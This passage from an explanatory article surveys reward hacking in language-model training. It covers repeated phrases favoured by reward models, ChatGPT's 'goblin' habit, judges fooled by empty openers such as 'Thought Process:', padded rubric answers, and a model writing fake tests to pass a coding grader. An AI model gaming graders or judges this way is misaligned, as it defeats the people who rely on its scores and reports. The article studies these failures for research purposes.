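These experiments show that the failures can happen, but they don't establish how often. Pang and colleagues used small, specialised models, created the Sudoku flaws on purpose, and set the KL penalty in those tests to get the highest score, which favours exploitation.

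The proposed remedies for reward hacking all have drawbacks. Imitation updates or a KL penalty keep the generator close to familiar text, but they also limit its improvement when the original model is poor or good examples are scarce. Collecting new human labels on the generator's latest outputs corrects the scorer where the generator is exploiting it, but people must keep labelling as the outputs change. For translation, that can mean hiring bilingual speakers or professional translators for every round.

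## What do today's reward models and AI judges make models repeat?

Those experiments mostly used small, specialised models as generators and scorers. More recent studies use far more capable models in both roles, and training still produces repeated words and phrases. The type of scorer largely determines what gets repeated.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues describe in detail the habits that a reward model can produce in a current chat model. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, to write counselling replies and another to write short stories. In both runs, the reward model was the only scorer.

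For counselling, the prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the policy wrote the counsellor's next reply. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 samples based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and it picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test cases. For stories, the prompts came from LitBench, a public dataset for judging creative writing, and the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories.

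The researchers also tested the policy on benchmarks that played no part in the reward. In MindEval, the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and an AI judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing grades 96 stories from 0 to 100.

| Run | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
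| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |

The first column shows the best score during training, not the score at the start. In both runs, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. The counselling model's MindEval score rose before it fell, so its reward model was a useful guide for part of the run. Two other AI judges rated the same counselling conversations, and their average ratings fell by 0.26 and 0.50 from the peak, so the decline does not depend on one judge.

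Repetition accounts for some of that decline. One of MindEval's five criteria covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Ratings on this criterion dropped from 3.29 to 2.52, while ratings on the other four dropped by 0.12 to 0.25. Since the overall score is the average of the five, this criterion accounts for about half the loss. The rest came from criteria such as clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient, so the replies also got worse in ways other than repetition.

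The two best-known habits from these runs, starting about 60% of replies with "Okay" and using "galactic" in nearly every story, also appeared in replies to 1,000 conversations and 971 story prompts that were not used in training. The model had therefore learned general habits rather than fixed responses to particular prompts.

The model also developed a habit of naming r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts originated, in the reasoning it writes before each story. The share of these passages that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model did not score the reasoning, but naming the forum might have steered the story towards a style that the reward model scored highly. The habit might also have spread by accident.

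Most of the habits were broader than a single word. In a companion run, a second language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring replies and listed 20 faults that the reward model appeared to reward. They include asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, and inserting asides between dashes. By the end of the run that did not penalise these faults, over 90% of replies had at least one, and the average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start.

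The sample replies combine these habits. One patient mentions meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her. The trained model mistakes this for the couple's first date, asks what she was like, and offers to change the subject. Another patient says praying is all they can do. The reply opens with "Okay, I hear you", praises prayer, and ends by asking whether the patient wants to discuss something else or keep going. Three of the four sample replies begin with "Okay".

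It is less clear that the reward model favoured the words themselves. Baldo and colleagues describe the stories as collapsing into one theme, and the faults listed for story writing include plots that escalate to cosmic stakes whatever the prompt. The reward model may have favoured grand plots, and "galactic" may have spread because it is common in them. "Okay" may have come with a chatty style that the psychologists liked. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same text with and without each word.

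### Can a reward model notice a habit?

In the main counselling run, the policy kept opening its replies with "Okay". The reward model could hardly detect this repetition because each conversation came from the dataset and the policy added only one reply to it.

Baldo and colleagues therefore tried multi-turn training. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with another language model, which played the patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average score. The reward model could now give a lower score to a reply that said "Okay" for the third time.

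This did not prevent reward hacking. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. Some faults were the same as before, including stacked questions and questions that offer a choice of answers.

The openings may have changed, however. The 13 faults found in the companion multi-turn run do not include casual openers such as "Okay", but they do include stock closing questions about whether there is anything else to discuss. The reward model may have discouraged repetition within a conversation. But it scores only one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect that a thousand other patients are getting the same closing question.

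### A model that wrote only "Thought Process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which giving an AI judge a reference answer failed almost completely to keep it from being fooled. The reference answer should have made the judge harder to fool, because the judge could check each attempt against it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the model's response and the reference answer, and judged whether the response's answer matched the reference. The model earned a reward of 1 if the judge answered yes and 0 if it answered no.

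During the run, the attempts shortened sharply, to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases, its entire output was "Thought Process:". In another 3%, it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were similar announcements not followed by a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

All of the repetition is across answers, and it is more extreme than in the counselling run because the answers consist only of the stock opening.

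The judge's preferences do not explain why the model came to use this phrase. In later tests, the same judge accepted "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." at similar rates, all close to 91% on a set of school arithmetic problems. Yet the trained model used one opener almost exclusively. The analysis by Sinha and colleagues would predict this if "Thought Process:" had a small initial advantage.

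The run had a KL penalty, but its strength $\beta$ was only 0.01. Under the best policy for such a penalty, a score lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{0.1/0.01} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even a small advantage over honest attempts could therefore have outweighed the penalty.

### How often do judges accept an empty answer?

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They used ten responses that contained no answer, so every yes from a judge was an error. Four of the responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers, including "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five datasets that ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. The general-purpose judges were instructed to say no if a solution was incomplete.

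The judges below are all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these rates are not estimates for current judges. The last column shows each judge's worst result for a single response on a single dataset.

| Judge | Average rate of acceptance | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
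| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Averages can make a judge look safer than it is, because a model in training can exploit just one response that fools the judge. On the MATH dataset of school-level problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted most of the empty responses less than a quarter of the time, but it accepted a single blank space 57.7% of the time.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal attempts at the questions, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with those of human graders, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Sudoku scorers' high test accuracy was similarly misleading.

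A larger judge was not necessarily safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted empty responses about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. If so, the judge accepts an empty response because its own solution matches the reference.

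To test this idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the attempt and the reference answer. The large Qwen judge's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the explanation fits mathematics much better than general reasoning.

Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. It lowered the large Qwen judge's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

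*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a different task, checking real answers to medical questions against rubrics, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. These rates are not comparable with those for empty responses, but they show that the choice of judge still makes a large difference. The answers were written before any training against the judge, and such training tends to make a judge's errors more common.

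### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

Mahmoud and colleagues measured that increase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earned. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

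Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

About a fifth of the errors occurred because the judge gave credit for an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific claim the criterion required. Such a judge rewards an answer for mentioning a subject, even if the answer says nothing correct about it.

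But a stronger judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that rule something out. HealthBench's human-written rubrics were less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

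This imbalance favours stock phrases. Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one is met if the answer recommends seeing a doctor. A standard sentence recommending this adds 0.1 to the score. If no criterion covers padding, the sentence doesn't lower the score even when the answer didn't need it. The same sentence can add 0.1 on every prompt whose rubric has a similar criterion. A second copy in the same answer adds nothing, so this kind of reward encourages repetition across answers but not within them.

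Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model could collect these points by, for example, adding boilerplate disclaimers. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not identify any specific phrase. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

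The effect on quality depended on whether the graders used the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. If the panel's judgments without the rubric are closer to the intended goal, this result meets even the strict definition of reward hacking.

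*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes several story-writing models, each trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Their stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

### Foreign characters in the middle of a story

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that a model trained to write stories with a fixed rubric produced stray non-English tokens in some of them, along with the rise in repeated n-grams described earlier. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of the next token are, fell to 73% of its starting value, compared with 93% under the paper's own method.

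A similar fault appeared in Baldo and colleagues' companion story run, which used a reward model as the scorer. By step 15, the language model checking for faults had found high-scoring stories with random non-English characters, malformed words and broken phrases in the middle of sentences.

These fragments need not have raised the score. A rubric about plot and character may have no criterion for a stray Chinese character, and a reward model trained on readable stories may have seen few such errors. In either case, a good story could keep its high score despite the fragment, and training would reinforce the fragment along with the rest. BLEURT's tolerance of repetitive translations was similar.

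### More words, more chances to match

Some scorers compare a model's output with a list of correct items. If a scorer penalizes wrong or redundant items only slightly, the model can raise its score by adding more items.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. The model could use any emotion words, and a formula scored them against labels chosen by people. The formula used emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, so that a reasonable synonym would not count as a mistake. Extra synonyms therefore did not lower the score, and each additional word was another chance to match a label. The trained model answered with long lists of overlapping emotion words.

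The lists raised the model's score by less than one point, which was evidently enough for it to keep producing them. The model scored 68.39 on the main test without a penalty, and between 67.60 and 68.05 when the researchers added one of three penalties for using more words than the human labels did.

The preference for emotion words also seems to have hurt the model on tests that asked only whether a feeling was positive or negative, where it did slightly worse than its predecessor. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to name nuanced emotions when a simple label would have been enough.

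Repeating whole arguments can also earn rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as judges. (This is a different Wang team from the two behind the survey and CHERRL.) The model compared two answers, wrote a critique and chose the one it judged better. It earned one reward for choosing correctly and another if its critique resembled one written by a person.

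The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model began making too many points, and its benchmark performance fell. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match the human's. Irrelevant points lower precision, so this should have discouraged padding, but after extended training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for the critique rose while its reward for choosing correctly fell.

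Wang and colleagues do not spell out the arithmetic, but an example shows how repetition could defeat the F1 score. Suppose that the human critique makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

The critique doesn't earn the additional reward, which requires a score above 0.5. If the model repeats its one matching point five more times and the scorer counts every copy, six of the nine points match and precision rises to 2/3. The F1 score rises to 0.57, so the critique earns the reward without adding any new ideas.

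Plain word precision also rewarded repetition, so BLEU capped how many times each word could count. Wang and colleagues instead changed the prompt for the model that compared critiques, telling it to check first whether the same argument appeared several times.

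## How did "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models?

Most of the habits described so far come from research experiments. The best-documented case in a widely used product is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the overuse to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

The word usually appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins." A product manager told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin." Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* quotes the interview and reports that he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions.

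### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked staff to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often a typical user would have seen either word. The company did not find the increases alarming at the time.

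A larger rise in the use of "goblin" came with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI checked where the word appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each defined by a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message). The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

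The habit also grew under some other personalities. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's chart of the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881.4% (about fortyfold) under Nerdy, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical. They barely changed or fell under Professional and Efficient.

### What the Nerdy reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that the cause was the part of training that taught the model to follow these personalities. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

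The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, although some reports describe it as a share of answers or of sentence pairs. If OpenAI had examined 21 datasets and found the tendency in 16 of them, the result would be 76.2%. Within each of those 16, many goblin answers could still have scored below goblin-free ones, as long as they scored higher overall. The percentage also does not show how large the advantage was, which largely determines how far a word spreads.

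### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so it does not directly explain why goblins also appeared in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 10% to 40% and the rate without it rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, both would have quadrupled, though goblins would still be rare without the prompt.

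A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes a word more likely in response to one prompt can also make it more likely in response to others, just as it can spread the word from one sentence of a story to the next.

OpenAI describes a second route, through training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and developers often use an existing model to write them. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained the word "goblin", so the model used it more often during reinforcement learning. Some of that output then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the word. The habit then no longer depended on the reward, because the model was learning to imitate whatever the examples contained.

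OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI does not say how much each route contributed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments prompted partly by the goblin case. (This is a different Zhao from the one in the "Thought Process:" experiment.) They trained small models under one system prompt to imitate answers containing "Goblin", then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other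 prompts. After training under a playful-mentor prompt, use of the word was much more confined to the training prompt, with a rate about 62 percentage points above the average for the others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default persona, its usual manner as an assistant, which influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to that default changes the persona itself, so the habit spreads to other prompts. Training under an unusual prompt affects answers to other prompts less. If this holds for ChatGPT, training on Nerdy answers alone should have kept "goblin" mostly within Nerdy answers, and recycled examples in general training data would be a likelier cause of the wider spread.

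But those models learned "Goblin" by imitation, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model on coding problems with a grader that it could fool by writing its own test. The model submitted a wrong solution with a fake test 49.8% of the time under the programmer prompt used in training, and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that explicitly forbade this. So a habit learned through reinforcement learning can spread to other prompts without recycled data, but how much each route contributed at OpenAI is still unknown.

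### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions. Moving those users to the other personalities would cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the reward had played no part.

OpenAI then removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words, but both changes came too late for GPT-5.5.

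Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction.

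OpenAI's changes to the reward and the data address the cause it identified. In *Where the goblins came from*, PC Gamer overlooks these changes when it doubts that OpenAI dealt with the root cause. It also calls the instruction a band-aid, which is fair because the instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain such a habit without knowing the word in advance. They added a KL penalty that applied only to answers under the default prompt, to keep the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. Llama-3.1-8B still used "Goblin" in 64.0% of answers under its training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%.

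### How strong is the evidence?

OpenAI's account is convincing about where "goblin" appeared. It is weaker on whether the reward favoured the word itself, because the audit compared answers that the model happened to write. As with "galactic" and grand plots, the scorer may have favoured the playfulness that came with the word. The Deep Feed (2026), a news site, obscures this possibility by reporting that the reward preferred creature metaphors to "equivalent outputs without them". The outputs answered the same problem, but OpenAI does not claim that they were otherwise equivalent.

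Scoring a fixed text with and without the word would be a better test. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this for the phrase "rather than", which has become common in research papers. All four reward models it tested scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. The paper also compared ordinary answers that people had judged, but it cautions that those with the phrase may differ in other ways the judges liked. The same caution applies to the goblin audit, and OpenAI reports no test with fixed text.

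OpenAI's explanation also leaves out what produced the Nerdy score. The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters enjoyed goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. His guess is close to OpenAI's explanation, but the scorer could equally have been an AI judge with a prompt about nerdiness.

The first goblins are also unexplained. The feedback loop OpenAI describes begins with rewarded answers that already contain the tic, and its post does not establish why the model used goblins in particular. The company argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this "reasonable but not enough", because internet culture can still supply the vocabulary. That objection is a good one, since a prompt that demands playful language would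 make a fashionable playful word more likely, and the clustering in Nerdy is therefore compatible with an internet origin. The choice of creature may also have been nearly accidental. If a scorer rewards whimsical metaphors in general, training tends to favour whichever one the model already uses slightly more.

There is some outside evidence for the habit, but none for its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted on the forum LessWrong shortly before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which did not use the anti-goblin instruction and confirmed the pattern from its own traffic.

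The post's own tests found few mentions of goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Without the Codex prompt, five GPT models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers about fantasy and adventure. The post cites these results as evidence against an origin in training on human feedback. That conclusion is too strong, because a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and a habit present in 1% of answers would be missing from about 90% of ten-answer samples.

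### Was it reward hacking?

Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thinks this was reward hacking. He told Northeastern Global News that OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means while the model optimised for a very narrow version of it. OpenAI's post does not use the term "reward hacking", but presents the case as an example of how rewards can shape behaviour in unexpected ways and how models can carry rewarded behaviour into unrelated situations.

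Whether the goblin habit counts as reward hacking is a different question for the Nerdy personality than for the rest of ChatGPT. Under the Nerdy prompt, a single goblin metaphor is arguably what the user asked for. The fault appears only across many answers, as it did with "Okay" in the counselling replies. If "goblin" earned more reward than an equally playful alternative, it was a high-value token and the habit fits the broad definition of reward hacking. The audit makes this plausible but does not establish it.

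Outside the Nerdy personality, the word "goblin" did not earn the Nerdy reward. Its use there was a side effect of training elsewhere, so it is better described as a style reward having too broad an effect. There is no evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense in either setting, because OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy or any other measure of quality. The closest example of a failed task is an anecdote in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

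Commentators disagree about how worrying this harmless habit is. PC Gamer considers it minor compared with AI's other unexplained quirks. Riedl sees it as a symptom of rushed development, in which companies commit a data centre to training for months and discover unwanted behaviour only afterwards. GPT-5.5 fits that description because OpenAI began training it before understanding the problem in GPT-5.4.

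*The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, argues that OpenAI noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun, which a text search can find. It says most such habits are likely to be harder to see, like a shift in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools, and concludes that rewards given in one context probably affect behavior in others much more often than anyone notices. The first point has some support, since even "goblin" was included in the November check only because one researcher asked. The claim about frequency is a guess, because the essay gives no count of other cases.

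## How is this related to Goodhart's law and specification gaming?

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem behind these habits in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, traces the better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin in 1996, while other writers credit Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

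Goodhart's own version of the law is more useful here because it describes the breakdown of a relationship between two quantities. A phrase can be a fair sign of good writing in ordinary text but stop being one once training rewards a generator for using it.

### Four ways a score and quality come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

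Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that a score $S$ is an answer's quality $X$ plus a random error $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky error. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[S]\big).$$

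When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average and be about 1.25 points better.

Only half of the apparent gain is real, but noise of this kind never makes quality fall as the score rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant of Goodhart's law as the one that seems easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it. Discounting corrects the estimate of each answer's quality, but it doesn't change which answer is chosen, because halving every answer's lead leaves the answers in the same order.

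A scorer estimates the worth of thousands of words from limited data, so it overrates some rare words by chance, and training favours those words. The error has to be tied to a particular word to produce a verbal habit, because errors that vary at random from answer to answer favour no word in particular. "Conduct", the rare word that one of Pang and colleagues' translators came to overuse, may be an example. A retrained run settled on a different phrase, as might happen if chance determines which words the scorer overrates.

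Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes text into a range where nobody has checked the score. The scorer may have learned a relationship that was accurate only for ordinary text. BLEURT's tolerance of repetitive translations fits this description because its training data contained almost none. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change at the extreme. One "I hear you" may comfort a patient, but the tenth in the same conversation probably won't.

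In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. The ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translations fit this pattern well. Experts rarely marked an ellipsis as a serious error, but adding one doesn't correct the rest of the sentence. "Galactic" also fits if readers liked ambitious stories and the word just tended to appear in them.

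Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, where British officials supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. No word-level case from training clearly fits, because training would spread a rewarded phrase through a model that, unlike the breeders, neither wanted the reward nor understood the scheme. The variant does fit people who deliberately try to fool a scorer, as Zhao and colleagues did when they tested "Solution" and other empty openers on a range of judges.

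The mechanisms can also combine. Ellipses began as a causal mistake, but training then spread them far beyond anything the experts had marked.

### Can any score be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could rule out such failures in advance. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. Writing $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the two averages, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

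$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

They then proved that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards rules out reward hacking only if one of them is constant, and so gives no guidance, or both rank all policies in the same order.

It isn't enough for the score to rank individual answers correctly. Suppose that a policy can write a gibberish story, a decent one or an excellent one, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2. The scorer can't tell decent from excellent and gives them 0, 1 and 1. It never places a worse story above a better one, but it can still place a worse policy above a better one:

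| Policy | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% excellent, 40% gibberish | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Always decent | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Switching from the mixture to the decent story raises the score and lowers quality. A score avoids this only if it puts the decent story exactly halfway between the other two. The general proof also relies on averages being linear in how often a policy does each thing. Language models sample their continuations, so they are mixtures of this kind.

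The result changes if the designer considers only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial safe pairs then always exist.

The theorem does not imply that training on an imperfect score will make text worse. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. In the story example, a policy that began by writing each story a third of the time would drop the gibberish and end up writing the other two equally often. Its average quality would rise from 1 to 1.5, even though the score is hackable by this definition.

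*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The score must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and optimising it must produce a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Going by the outside benchmarks, the "empower" run in CHERRL meets this definition, but the "feel free" run does not, because the bonus only made its improvement smaller.

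### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised text against the smaller models only, and tracked both those models' scores and the gold model's.

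They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

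Each method has its own $\alpha$, which reflects the early gain, and $\beta$, which reflects how fast the scorer's errors offset that gain. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held for $n$ up to 60,000.

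Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart. Simple noise alone could not explain their results, because it would never make the gold score fall.

Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so its effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings. Distance also doesn't reliably predict over-optimisation across models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, in training without a KL penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters severely over-optimised at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

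The design's main weakness for studying verbal habits is the gold model. If it and the small models all overrated "Certainly!", the gold score would rise as the phrase spread. The counselling and story runs by Baldo and colleagues are reassuring because they showed the same rise and fall on outside benchmarks.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reused the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much more data would help. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score reached through optimisation grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. With growth of this form, squaring the number of comparisons would raise the highest score by only about 40%. For the smallest scorer, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$, although a plain logarithm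 did almost as well at 99.0%. The theory behind the curve also gives a rule for how far to train, which is to let the KL divergence grow in line with $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, so the rule still needs testing in actual training runs.

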